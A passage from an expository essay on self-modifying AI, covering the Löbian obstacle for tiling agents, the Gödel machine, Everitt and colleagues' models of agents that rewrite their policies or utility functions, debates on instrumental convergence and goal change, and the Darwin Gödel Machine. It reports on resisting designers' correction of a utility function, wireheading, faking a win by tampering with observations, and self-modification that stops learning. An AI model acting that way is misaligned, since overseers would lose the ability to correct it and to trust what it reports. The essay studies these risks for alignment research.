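But the program isn't an agent. It would print the same lines even if lowering the limit only did harm, so it fails the causal test that Kenton and colleagues proposed. Minimal agency also requires a norm of the system's own to succeed or fail by, and the program has none. Kleene's theorem removes one apparent obstacle to an agent that works on itself from a complete description, but it doesn't help explain what would make such a system an agent.

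Having one's own text is also different from knowing what one will do. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts the complete structural description that an automaton would need to replicate with the complete functional description that a self-improving AI would need. Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program text, whether the program has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have that property or none do. *The Self-Improvement Problem* considers a related question about pairs of an agent and a modification it might adopt. Similarly, a woman with a perfect map of her own brain would know where every cell was, but might still be unable to predict whether she would want whisky that evening.

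### Building a successor

Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but one can often prove things about a particular program. A cautious system could therefore wait to change itself until it had proved the change safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this idea in 2013, treating self-modification as building a successor. They called their agents "tiling" agents because each agent passes a property on to the next, so the property repeats over time like a pattern of tiles across a floor. *seeking collaborators*, a description of a research project on the problem, explains that researchers usually imagine the predecessor and the successor as the same agent at different times.

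Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, build this view into their model. Each action determines both the agent's effect on the outside world and its next internal state, so an agent stays the same by choosing an identical successor. They don't have to settle whether the successor is the same individual, which is hard to say about Parfit's divided man. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, in *Embedded Agency* (2019), likewise group an AI that improves itself with people who build an AI, since in both cases an agent delegates to one that may be more capable.

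Under the definition in *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), an agent at one moment trusts an agent at another if the first would not prefer to modify the second, given the opportunity. A woman who decides at breakfast to have a burrito for lunch usually trusts her noon self in this sense. The woman who pours away her whisky doesn't trust her Tuesday self if she would rather have removed the craving than the whisky.

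Yudkowsky and Herreshoff held that an agent has to be able to trust its successor because of the successor's general properties, since it can't predict everything a more capable successor will do. If an agent could predict every move of a better chess player, it would already play just as well. An obvious property to look for is that the successor acts only on sound proofs.

### The Löbian obstacle

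Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent that has a safe default action and a clever component that suggests alternatives. The agent follows a suggestion only if it comes with a proof that the expected result is at least as good as that of the default. The proof must be in some formal theory T, such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Anyone who believes that T proves only truths can see that this agent should do at least as well as its default.

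Now suppose the suggestion is that the agent should rewrite itself into a successor with the same design, which will also act on proofs in T. The agent could try to reason as follows:

1. The successor will either take its own default action or follow a suggestion.
2. If it takes the default, it will do exactly as well as the default.
3. If it follows a suggestion, T proves that the suggestion is at least as good as the default.
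4. Whatever T proves is true.

Therefore the successor will do at least as well as its default.

The agent can confirm the first three steps by reading the successor's source code. The fourth step is that T's proofs are reliable, which human designers assumed when they trusted the original agent. But the agent has to prove everything in T, so it would have to prove this in T too.

M. H. Löb proved in 1955 that this is impossible for any consistent theory that includes ordinary arithmetic. By Löb's theorem, if T proves □A → A, where □A means "T proves A", then T proves A. So unless T can prove A, it cannot prove that its proof of A would be reliable. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case in which A is a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. If T proves that it will never prove a contradiction, then it does prove one. The fourth step applies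 to every statement, including 0 = 1, so a theory that could prove that step would be inconsistent and would prove that every action, however disastrous, was at least as good as the default.

The proof of Löb's theorem relies on self-reference, much as the program above does. A sentence can describe its own text, so there is a sentence S that T can prove equivalent to "if T proves S, then A". Suppose T proves □A → A.

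1. Because of how S is built, T proves S → (□S → A).
2. T can reason about its own proofs, so it also proves □S → (□□S → □A).
3. T proves that whatever it proves, it proves that it proves, so it has □S → □□S. With step 2, this gives □S → □A.
4. Combining this with □A → A gives □S → A.
5. But □S → A is equivalent to S, so T proves S.
6. Since T proves S, it also proves □S, and then by step 4 it proves A.

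Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, gives a more practical illustration. A machine builds an assistant that reasons in the same theory, and the assistant reports that it has proved a statement the machine needs before it can act. The machine knows that the assistant reasons exactly as it does, but it cannot infer that the statement is true. It has to check the proof line by line, even though it knows what the outcome will be.

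Fallenstein and Soares show how an agent can go wrong if it trusts its successors without proof. They imagine an agent that wants a button to get pressed and doesn't care when. It can press the button now, or do nothing and face the same choice a moment later. If it does nothing, its next self will either press the button or have found a proof that the button will get pressed eventually. Because the agent trusts its next self, it concludes that the button will get pressed in either case and that it can wait. Every later self reasons the same way, so the button never gets pressed.

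They call this the procrastination paradox. A drinker makes a similar mistake when she puts off stopping every day because she is sure she will stop tomorrow. If the agent reasons in ZFC, it can't prove that its successor is trustworthy, so it presses the button at once. The Löbian obstacle therefore prevents the paradox, and a good solution to the obstacle has to prevent it by other means.

Löb's theorem doesn't always prevent trust. Suppose two copies of a program are playing a game, and each will cooperate if it can prove that the other will. If there is a proof that both cooperate, each copy will find it and cooperate. This statement has the form □A → A and the theory can prove it, so by Löb's theorem the theory also proves that both cooperate. *Math for AI safety* reports that researchers have since checked Löbian cooperation by machine. The programs succeed because acting on the proof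 makes its conclusion true, whereas proving that an arbitrary rewrite is safe doesn't make it safe.

### Ways round the obstacle

The simplest solution is for each agent to use a stronger theory than its successor. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each later theory be the previous one plus the assumption that everything the previous one proves is true. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅, and so on. After seven rewrites the agent uses ZFC, and the argument can't justify another rewrite. Each rewrite also leaves the agent with a weaker theory, even though the rewrites are meant to improve it.

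Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of theories in which each can prove the next trustworthy, so that an agent could keep rewriting itself indefinitely. These proofs cover only certain statements, roughly those claiming that something a computer could check is true at every step. Some important safety claims have this form, such as the claim that the agent will never destroy the world.

Weaver instead changes what the agent has to conclude from a proof. He calls a statement assertible if there is a perfect rational justification for asserting it. His theories can prove that all of their own theorems are assertible, and they avoid contradiction because they don't include the general principle that whatever is assertible is true. The designer lets the agent act when a statement is assertible, just as it would if it had proved the statement. This solves the problem of the machine and its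 assistant.

Handing over to a successor that acts for itself is harder, because the agent has to approve in advance of whatever the successor might do. Weaver suggests letting the second agent think but not act, which for a machine that modifies itself could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite. He also describes a solution without this limit, in which each agent's standard for acting contains a number that is one less than its predecessor's, and the sequence never ends. Ordinary whole numbers can't keep shrinking forever, and he admits that the system is nonstandard.

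*Working through a small tiling result*, a blog post from May 2025, revisits an older idea using a program that must say whether it wants some chocolate and whether it accepts another program as its successor. The program and every later program in any chain of successors should take the chocolate. If the program accepts only successors that it can prove will always lead to this result, Löb's theorem prevents it from accepting even itself. The post therefore changes the standard, so that a program is good if it takes the chocolate and accepts only successors that are provably good by the same standard. The program can then accept itself, because it only has to prove that whenever it accepts a successor, there is a proof that the successor is good.

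To conclude that every successor takes the chocolate, someone still has to trust those later proofs. The post also calls the method brittle. For instance, the program would reject a successor that looks for a proof that there is a proof that its own successor is good.

Perhaps an agent shouldn't require proof. People trust pilots without it, and Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. Demski and colleagues take up this suggestion with agents that maximise expected utility using updateless decision theory. Under this theory, an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it learned what situation it was in.

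One of their examples shows why such an agent has less reason to modify itself. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being disposed to pay is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. After heads, paying loses $10. An agent that follows causal or evidential decision theory would refuse to pay at that point, so before the toss it would want to change its disposition. An updateless agent doesn't need to change because it would already pay.

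Demski and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an updateless agent never strictly prefers modifying itself to the best action that leaves it unchanged. The agent must know that it will use the same decision rule later, but not what it will choose. The assumptions are demanding. A modification can change only one of the agent's responses, and the environment can't treat a response differently because a modification produced it. The agent must also know how good its later choice will be, or overestimate it. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing what it is.

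*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned manuscript, claims that the agent's mistakes about its later choices only have to shrink to zero on average as it learns. This version requires either a further condition on how the agent's choices are related or an agent that keeps exploring its environment. The claim is provisional until other mathematicians have checked it. According to Fallenstein and Soares, the procrastination paradox reappears in almost the same form in a probabilistic system that Paul Christiano and others designed to avoid the Löbian obstacle, so using probabilities alone doesn't prevent it.

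*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* requires only that an agent trust its successor approximately and over a limited period. This is closer to how people trust one another, but small risks add up over many generations. If each successor has a 1% chance of losing the property that matters, the chance that the property survives 100 generations is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A commenter on *Working through a small tiling result* suggests reducing the permitted risk with each generation to keep the total low. If the risk starts at 0.5% and halves each generation, the total never reaches 1%. But each agent would then need more confidence in its successor than its predecessor had in it, even if the successors were becoming harder to understand.

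### The Gödel machine

All of these agents judge rewrites by some standard, which raises the question of whether they could rewrite the standard too. In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, which is designed to be able to rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs about its own code. It makes a rewrite once it proves that doing so would be more useful than continuing to search.

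Fallenstein and Soares argue that the Gödel machine faces the Löbian obstacle too, because it can't prove that a new version using the same theory would be consistent. It also has trouble proving that a rewrite is better than staying as it is. The machine can't rule out that its theory is inconsistent, and an inconsistent theory proves everything. If the theory is inconsistent, the unmodified machine might approve any action, including by chance the best possible one, and the machine can't prove that a rewrite would do better than that.

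Anyone building a Gödel machine would also have to decide what evaluates changes to the evaluator. *Deconstructing Superintelligence* (Perrier, 2026) credits Bas Steunebrink and Schmidhuber with observing that the builder must either accept a recursive loop of evaluators or declare something fixed. Perrier says the original Gödel machine keeps something fixed, since it judges rewrites against a fixed background, much as the later Darwin Gödel Machine judges them against fixed benchmarks.

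The choice is less stark if a part can stay fixed during one rewrite and change in the next. The old checker could examine its proposed replacement and approve it before handing over. This doesn't need an endless loop, because the old checker decides before it is replaced. But a flawed checker may approve a worse replacement.

### What Perrier proves

Perrier argues that unlimited self-modification threatens a system's identity. Perrier starts from the premise that the part of the system making a change must stay unmodified at least until the change is complete. Perrier calls this stable part the supplement, a term borrowed from Jacques Derrida, and asks what happens when a system can modify its supplement as well.

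Perrier formalizes this by representing a system's activities as operators, which turn one state into another. U updates the system, D applies the tests the system uses to tell its own features apart, and R produces the system's description of itself. Two operators commute if their order makes no difference. For example, putting on a hat and putting on gloves commute, but putting on socks and putting on shoes do not. The expression [U, D] stands for UD − DU, which is zero if U and D commute.

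The main theorem is about self-description. Suppose R is built from the tests in D, and an update U changes those tests so that U and D don't commute. Then U and R don't commute, except in special cases where the differences cancel. For example, a machine might describe itself as responding to noises above 60 decibels and then change how it measures loudness. If it describes itself again, the new description generally won't match the old one carried through the update.

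Perrier likens such a system to the liar paradox ("This sentence is false"). The algebra doesn't support the comparison well, because in Perrier's treatment the paradox arises when two operators commute, whereas the theorem is about operators that don't. When a machine changes and its old description no longer fits, the description is outdated, but this doesn't create a contradiction.

A corollary of the algebra concerns identity. Let Π be an operator that picks out whatever makes the system the same system over time. If neither updating nor testing disturbs this structure, Π commutes with both U and D. Perrier shows that Π must then commute with [U, D] as well, which rules out many candidates. But this isn't an additional hurdle, because any Π that commutes with both operators meets it automatically:

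Π(UD − DU) = UΠD − DΠU = (UD − DU)Π

So the corollary doesn't rule out a suitable structure. For example, each robot in a group could carry a serial number of 1 or 2. A robot could rewrite every test it uses to examine itself, but nothing it does would alter its number. Even if its updates and tests don't commute, the number stays the same under both and can appear in every description the robot gives of itself.

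Perrier accepts that the algebra alone doesn't exclude this kind of identity, but the paper concludes that no such structure exists unconditionally under strong self-modification. That conclusion also requires the premise that the system can alter everything about itself. Perrier argues that a superintelligence would be as adaptable as possible, so none of its components could be permanently fixed. Anyone who doubts this premise can accept the theorem and its corollary but reject the claim about identity.

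A serial number seems a poor basis for identity. If a robot kept its number but changed its goals, memories and abilities overnight, few people would think that what mattered about it had survived. Perrier is right that whether it is still the same robot depends on which feature one counts. But people also disagree about which features matter in human survival, so the problem isn't unique to self-modifying machines, and it doesn't follow from the algebra.

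### Replacing every part in turn

A system can keep some part fixed during each change without keeping any part fixed permanently. Suppose a system consists of two programs, A and B, and each can rewrite the other. On Monday, A rewrites B. On Tuesday, the new B rewrites A. One program stayed fixed during each change, but by Wednesday none of the original code is left. Neurath's sailors could replace their whole boat this way, as long as they always had something to stand on.

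Perrier's starting point therefore allows a system to change completely, as long as something stays fixed during each change. A and B meet this condition by taking turns staying fixed.

A system that builds a separate successor doesn't even have to change one part at a time. With the right tape, von Neumann's constructor could build a machine unlike itself in every respect and then switch itself off. The constructor stays unmodified while it builds, so this doesn't break the requirement either. If the new machine counts as the same system, the system has changed all its parts at once; otherwise, it has built something else and stopped.

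The original parts can't supervise changes made after they have been replaced. A approved the new B by A's standards, but the new B rewrote A by its own standards, which might have been slightly different. After many exchanges, the system could do something that both original programs would have rejected, even though every change passed the test in force at the time.

To prevent this, every change must preserve some property, though no particular piece of code has to last. Tiling results are about such properties. Demski and colleagues point out that the system must also preserve any other properties that the argument for tiling depends on. A system meant to keep a goal must therefore keep a standard that rejects changes to the goal, though it can replace the code that applies the standard. Tom Everitt and colleagues showed in 2016 that not every kind of agent has such a standard.

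People can also change their traits one at a time. The woman who practised refusing whisky relied on her stubbornness. She might later decide that she is too stubborn with her children, and use the patience that months of practice gave her to become more flexible. Over a long life she might change every trait she started with, each time relying on traits she was not changing at the time.

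## Whether a rational agent would rewrite its own goals

An artificial agent that can edit its own code might also be able to edit its goals. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a sufficiently intelligent system would usually choose not to change its goals. An agent is more likely to achieve its current goal if its later versions still pursue it, so an agent judging by that goal seems to have a reason to keep it. Similarly, a woman who cares about her health has a reason to refuse a drug that would make her stop caring about it.

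Omohundro called this tendency a drive. *Instrumental succession* explains that he meant a disposition, not a conscious urge, and that the philosopher Nick Bostrom later restated the drives as instrumental values. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain things, such as staying in existence and keeping one's goals, would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Gallow tested the thesis with decision theory in *Instrumental Convergence?* and found that even if an agent's desires are picked at random, rationality biases it toward keeping them. Some agents, however, would change their goals at the first opportunity because of how they value their own future.

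### Actions that replace the agent's policy or goals

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, put Omohundro's argument into mathematical form. In the usual model, an agent acts at each time step and then receives a percept, which is what it observes next. Its policy assigns an action to each history of actions and percepts, and its beliefs assign probabilities to the next percept. Its utility function gives each history a score between 0 and 1. The agent tries to maximise the sum of these scores, each multiplied by a discount factor γ < 1 for every step of delay.

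In Everitt and colleagues' version, as in Fallenstein and Soares's model, each action affects both the outside world and the agent itself. In Everitt and colleagues' version, the action affects the agent by selecting the policy or utility function it will use at the next step, which may be its current one. The agent can therefore turn itself into almost anything at any time, which is far more power over itself than any real system has.

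A self-modifying agent can't adopt every possible policy. A policy assigns an action to every possible history, so there are more possible policies than actions, and there can't be a separate action for adopting each one. Actions therefore contain only names of policies, such as program texts, and the agent can never adopt a policy that has no name.

Ordinary learning doesn't count as modification in this model. A program that plays better after a thousand games may have followed the same policy throughout, because a policy can assign one action to a short history and another to a long one. Self-modification in the broader sense would include this improvement.

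The model also starts with an agent that has beliefs, a utility function and a policy before it first acts. Its results can therefore show what changes agents would make to themselves, but not what makes something an agent.

### Three ways of valuing the future

Before it modifies itself, an agent has to estimate how good the future would be with and without the change. The estimate depends on which utility function scores the future and which policy the agent expects to follow. Everitt and colleagues compare three value functions, each of which sets the value of an action equal to the expected value of a sum:

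- Hedonistic: uₜ₊₁ + γV(π)
- Ignorant: uₜ + γVₜ(π)
- Realistic: uₜ + γVₜ(πₜ₊₁)

Here uₜ is the agent's present utility function, and uₜ₊₁ is the one its action selects for the next step. V(π) is the value of everything after that step if the agent keeps following its present policy, π, and πₜ₊₁ is the policy it would have after the change. The subscript on Vₜ means the present utility function also scores the later steps. In the hedonistic case, the agent scores each later step with whatever function it has selected by then.

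A hedonistic agent judges each future moment by the standards it will have then. An ignorant agent judges the future by its present standards, but predicts its behaviour as if it could never change. A realistic agent also uses its present standards, but correctly predicts how it would act after a change.

Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem about each:

- For a hedonistic agent, it is optimal to switch to a utility function that gives every history a score of 1, because no other option can score higher.
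- An ignorant agent assigns the same value to an action whatever self-modification comes with it, so it may modify itself or not.
- If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every later policy it adopts will also choose optimally by its original utility function.

### A two-step example

Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess program that submits its moves as text and gets a reward for winning. The program discovers a bug that lets it submit a command setting its utility function to "return 1", so that everything scores 1.

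Suppose the program has two moves left. The first won't end the game, and the program can rewrite its utility function only when it makes that move. On the second move, the best option wins with probability 0.8 and a random legal move with probability 0.2. The original utility function gives 1 for a win and 0 for anything else, and γ is 0.9. If the program switches to "return 1", it will have no reason to prefer any particular second move, so assume it picks at random.

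| Agent | Value of keeping the original function | Value of switching to "return 1" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.90 | Switches |
| Ignorant | 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | Keeps the original |

After the switch, the hedonistic agent will lose four games out of five but give every game a perfect score of 1. Foreseeing the losses wouldn't deter it from switching, because it will score them as highly as wins. From then on, it can gain only by spending more time in the same condition. Everitt and colleagues worry that such an agent might care only about surviving and be hard to stop, though they say it might equally not mind being shut down.

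The ignorant agent wrongly assumes that its present self will make the second move. If it breaks the tie in favour of switching, its real prospects fall from 0.72 to 0.18. Someone who pours a drink every night makes a similar mistake if she assumes that a drink will be as easy to refuse next year as it is now.

The realistic agent keeps its utility function, but it may still cheat by reprogramming the chessboard to show a win, since its utility function depends on what it observes. Everitt and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, because the agent would be corrupting its evidence without changing itself.

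### Hibbard's result and the realistic agent

A realistic agent does well by its original utility function almost by definition, since that is what it maximises. The theorem's main result is that the successors such an agent accepts also act optimally. Suppose that the current policy acts optimally and the agent is considering a successor that would respond badly to one percept. The agent assigns every percept some probability, so this bad response lowers the successor's expected value, and the agent does better by staying as it is. Any successor it does accept will therefore act optimally, and the same reasoning applies at the next step. The guarantee covers only situations that the agent actually reaches, so an acceptable successor might behave badly in others.

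Bill Hibbard had proved a weaker result in 2012. According to Everitt and colleagues, he showed that an agent of this kind has an optimal policy that never modifies itself. But other policies may be equally good, so he had to assume that the agent modifies itself only when it strictly gains by doing so. His result also holds for ignorant agents, which lose nothing by not modifying themselves but have no reason to avoid it. Everitt and colleagues drop Hibbard's assumption. A realistic agent may still rewrite itself, perhaps to run faster, but its later choices will be as good by the original standard whether or not it does.

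This stability can also be unwelcome. A realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct a mistake in its original utility function. Everitt and colleagues add that an agent whose utility function is supposed to change as it learns may rewrite itself so that it stops learning. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, discusses a related problem, in which an agent's utility function becomes inconsistent with its own definition. He proposes giving agents a model of themselves, partly to avoid this. He also thinks it is hard to prove that an AI will behave ethically, and suggests estimating the probability of failure and minimizing it.

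In Everitt and colleagues' model, beliefs and utility functions do not depend on the agent's self-modifications. The world therefore never reacts to how the agent has changed itself, which excludes the cases that divided Gauthier and Parfit. A realistic agent facing Parfit's robber would take the drug, since losing its present goal for a while serves that goal better than keeping it. Omohundro's argument therefore supports keeping a goal only where keeping it serves the goal, which is usually but not always the case.

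### Agents that make mistakes

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked whether a nearly perfect agent would be nearly as safe as a perfect one. They considered four kinds of error, each limited in size:

- The agent sometimes chooses an action that is worse than the best by up to ε.
- It has a slightly wrong version of the utility function that people want it to have.
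- It has slightly wrong beliefs about its environment.
- It uses the wrong discount factor.

They measured how much of the value still available at step t the agent could lose in the worst case. Suppose ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.9, so that the most the agent could gain from any step onward is 10. Up to a constant factor, their formulas give the following losses for the first three kinds of error:

| Error | Worst-case loss | Step 1 | Step 45 | Step 67 |
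|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect choices | ε/γᵗ⁻¹, up to 1/(1 − γ) | 0.01 | 1.03 | 10 |
| Wrong utility function | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Wrong beliefs | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 |

The rows are not directly comparable, because an error of 0.01 means something different in each. But only the first loss grows, and by step 67 it covers everything the agent could have achieved. Because of discounting, a loss at step 67 counts for about a thousandth as much at step 1 as it will when it arrives. An agent that can overlook anything worth less than 0.01 can therefore accept a rewrite that eventually leaves it with nothing. The heavier the discounting, the sooner this can happen. With γ at 0.99, it would take more than 900 steps.

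Wrong beliefs, a wrong utility function and a wrong discount factor don't have this effect. An agent that always picks the best option by its own slightly mistaken standards will keep those standards, because changing them would look worse by those same standards. Tětek and colleagues show that such an agent can lose no more than it could without the ability to modify itself.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every agent with imperfect choices would do so badly. Nobody in their model can correct the agent, either. They also note that when an agent is physically part of its world, with no sharp boundary between the two, it may be unclear which of its actions count as self-modification. Still, no real system always finds the best action, so Everitt and colleagues' theorem offers little reassurance about systems that anyone could build.

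### Could an agent come to reject its goal?

In all these models, an agent changes its goal through managerial control, by performing an action whose consequences it has evaluated. People can also change their intentions through evaluative control, when they change their minds about what to do. Omohundro's argument gives an agent a reason not to abandon its goals through managerial control, but it leaves open whether the agent could change its mind about them.

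Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, argues that a general AI, which would understand the world and itself as broadly as people do, might rewrite its own goals. He calls an agent fully autonomous if it can choose its own final goal. He argues only that such an AI is possible, not that anyone could build one today.

Totschnig's first argument is that an agent understands its goal in terms of its picture of the world, and that picture can change. Bostrom imagined an AI that is told to make as many paper clips as possible and turns the whole universe into them. The philosopher Steve Petersen asked whether these objects would still be paper clips once the AI had used up all the paper and all the people who might clip it. If the AI concluded that they wouldn't be, it would have a reason to stop. Totschnig thinks more precise wording can't prevent such surprises, because technical terms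 depend on theories that may turn out to be wrong. Someone today who received an old instruction about phlogiston, a substance chemists once believed in, would have to drop it or guess what its writers would have wanted if they had known better.

Bostrom himself accepted that an AI might discover that its earlier thinking about values was confused. He hoped that its final value would stay essentially the same while the AI came to understand it better. In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig replies that nobody can predict how an AI will understand the words of its goal, so for practical purposes the AI will be deciding what the goal is.

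This is a good reason to doubt that designers could predict what an AI would do with a goal stated in words, but a weaker reason to say that the AI would have changed its goal. The utility functions in Everitt and colleagues' model score histories of actions and percepts directly, so they contain no words to reinterpret. Designers face the same difficulty, however, when they try to write "serve humanity" as a score for histories. In a reply to Totschnig, *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, Dennis (2020) describes a gap between utility functions, which need a measurable quantity to maximise, and the more abstract goals people usually have in mind.

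Totschnig's second argument is about whether an agent would regard its goal as worth pursuing. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A general AI would understand what goals are.
2. A goal has authority only if it serves some value or principle.
3. A general AI would therefore know that a goal with nothing of this kind behind it is irrelevant.

Therefore it would adopt only goals that seem valid in the light of values it recognises.

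Totschnig's conclusion requires more than the AI knowing that its programmers picked its final goal arbitrarily. The AI might know this and have no tendency to do anything about it, just as a drinker may know that another glass serves nothing she values and still want one. The argument therefore works only if the final goal is like an intention rather than a craving. Bostrom warns against assuming that machines would resemble people in this way. Totschnig accepts the warning in principle, but points out that human intelligence is the only kind anyone knows, which makes it hard to tell its peculiarities from features that any intelligence would have.

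Even if an AI did judge its goal by its values, Callard's dilemma would still apply to how it acquired those values. Totschnig thinks the details depend on where values come from. Philosophers have traced them to the objective world, reason, evolution and the individual's will. He expects a general AI to change its original goal whichever of these views is right.

Dennis disagrees with both sides, arguing that an agent can change its utility function without meaning to. No agent has a perfect model of the world, because a perfect model would have to be as complex as the world. So an agent that avoids every action it believes would change its utility function might still change it by accident. It would then be in much the same position as Everitt and colleagues' ignorant agent. Tětek and colleagues' reassuring result about wrong beliefs doesn't cover this case, because their agents modify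 themselves through special actions and know what those actions do.

Dennis adds that a real system might not always maximise expected utility. It might accept a good option it can find quickly, or prefer a safe option to a risky one with a higher expected value. Such a system could deliberately change its utility function.

But she also denies that full autonomy requires the ability to change one's final goal. She imagines an AI whose fixed aim is to serve humanity. It might make paper clips until the world had enough, then decide to make something else. Most people would call it autonomous, although its highest goal never changed. This seems right about ordinary language, but Totschnig could reply that the AI is choosing only its means. Dennis leaves the matter open, because philosophers haven't agreed on what autonomy is. She also points out that Totschnig describes only values that an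 AI would acquire for itself. If designers could give an AI values that it couldn't change, it might be both fully autonomous and friendly to people.

Segerdahl (2022) thinks the participants in this debate assume that they should project a human self-image onto future AI, and disagree only about which image is right. He questions whether that aim makes sense, though he allows that his impression of the discussion may be mistaken. His worry applies more to Totschnig, whose general AI asks for reasons much as a philosopher would, than to Everitt and colleagues, whose agents are defined by equations.

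### Is it irrational to abandon a goal?

In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) accept that keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it, but they deny that an agent makes a mistake if it abandons the goal. They distinguish ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for reasons) from means-rationality (taking suitable means to the ends one has). Bostrom holds that an intelligent agent could have almost any final goal, so his argument can rely only on means-rationality.

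Suppose that Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days, and that she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She paints all day and doesn't press the button. On the second day she does nothing toward the goal, but by then she no longer has it. Southan and colleagues conclude that she never fails to take a required means to a goal she has.

One critic, in a discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* on the online forum LessWrong, argues that Marian makes her mistake on the first day. When she decides not to press the button, she still wants the wall to be blue and knows that it won't be unless she keeps wanting it, so keeping her goal is a necessary means to achieving it. Southan and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They agree that it is normally irrational to make sure that one will later lack the means one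 needs, but they make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself, because Marian no longer has the goal by the time she fails to achieve it.

The critic replies that means-rationality is about taking the necessary means, not avoiding failure, which seems correct. The exception is also hard to limit. Parfit's Russian nobleman expects to lose his ideals, so he signs a document that will give his land to the peasants even if he does. If nobody can be at fault for failing at a goal he no longer has, the nobleman would have made no mistake by leaving the document unsigned. Yet his goal plainly required him to sign it. Southan and colleagues limit their exception to the goal itself, but their reason for it would also excuse the nobleman for not signing.

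Other readers on LessWrong thought the argument assumed a very short-sighted agent. One of them, Petr, describes an agent that wants paper clips and can make ten of them in two ways, one of which will also make it want cakes instead. If it counts only the next ten paper clips, it has no reason to prefer either way. If it counts all the paper clips it will ever make, it has to avoid the change, because an agent that wants cakes will stop making paper clips. This second agent is realistic in Everitt and colleagues' sense. Petr allows an exception if people would switch the agent off on discovering that it wanted paper clips.

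Southan answered that the agent need not be short-sighted, because it can consider its whole future and still regard later failures as irrelevant if it will no longer have the goal. But this reasoning has an odd consequence if the agent also uses it to rank its options. In the two-step chess example, keeping the goal of winning brings at least a 20% risk of failing at a goal the agent still has, while dropping the goal brings no such risk. The agent would then have a positive reason to drop it, and would behave much like the hedonistic agent. Southan rejects the comparison with hedonistic agents, saying that the paper makes no prediction about what an AI will do and that abandoning a goal need not satisfy anything.

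On this narrower reading, the two sides may be using different standards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* distinguishes what someone has reason to do from what it would be coherent for her to do. Marian may have a good reason to press the button and still be coherent if she doesn't. Omohundro's argument requires only that the agent has a reason and acts on it.

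Whether an agent would act on such a reason depends on what having a goal involves. Seth Herd suggested in the same discussion that this is the point of disagreement. A realistic agent's goal is the standard by which it ranks every future, including futures in which it wants something else. Southan and colleagues think that a goal could be less than this, and that a superintelligence might have such goals. Another commenter replied that people are likely to build realistic agents, because people are roughly like that themselves and nobody has a good plan for making very useful agents that aren't. Southan found this plausible, but pointed out that it concerns the machines people are likely to build, whereas Bostrom's thesis is supposed to apply to any superintelligence, however alien.

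## AI systems that rewrite parts of themselves

Everitt and colleagues imagined agents that could turn into almost anything in a single step. The systems that engineers have built can rewrite only some of their parts, and people decide which. Most of these systems use a large language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. To make the model do a job, engineers add a scaffold, which consists of standing instructions, memory, tools and the code that connects them. A system can change its later dispositions by changing either its weights or its scaffold.

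### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite was worth making. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a trial. Their system starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to repair and extend software. The agent has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. Since the agent is itself a piece of software, it can also work on its own code. Each round goes as follows:

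1. A selection rule picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but gives every agent some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at test problems and proposes a feature to add.
3. The parent receives this proposal as a programming task and carries it out on its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts the test problems and gets a score.
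5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the system discards it.

A low score therefore doesn't eliminate an agent, but it does make it less likely to have offspring. Keeping low-scoring agents helped, because two of the best agent's ancestors did worse than their own parents.

After 80 rounds, the share of problems solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real repair tasks from open-source software. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best agents could view selected lines of a file instead of the whole file, and they made several attempts at a problem and used a language model to pick the best. The language model, the archive and the selection rule stayed fixed.

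In a comparison run, the original agent made all the changes to the other agents and never changed itself. Scores rose at first but soon levelled off. The full system probably did better because repairing software and rewriting one's own code require similar skills, so its agents got better at both.

### Changing the method and the test

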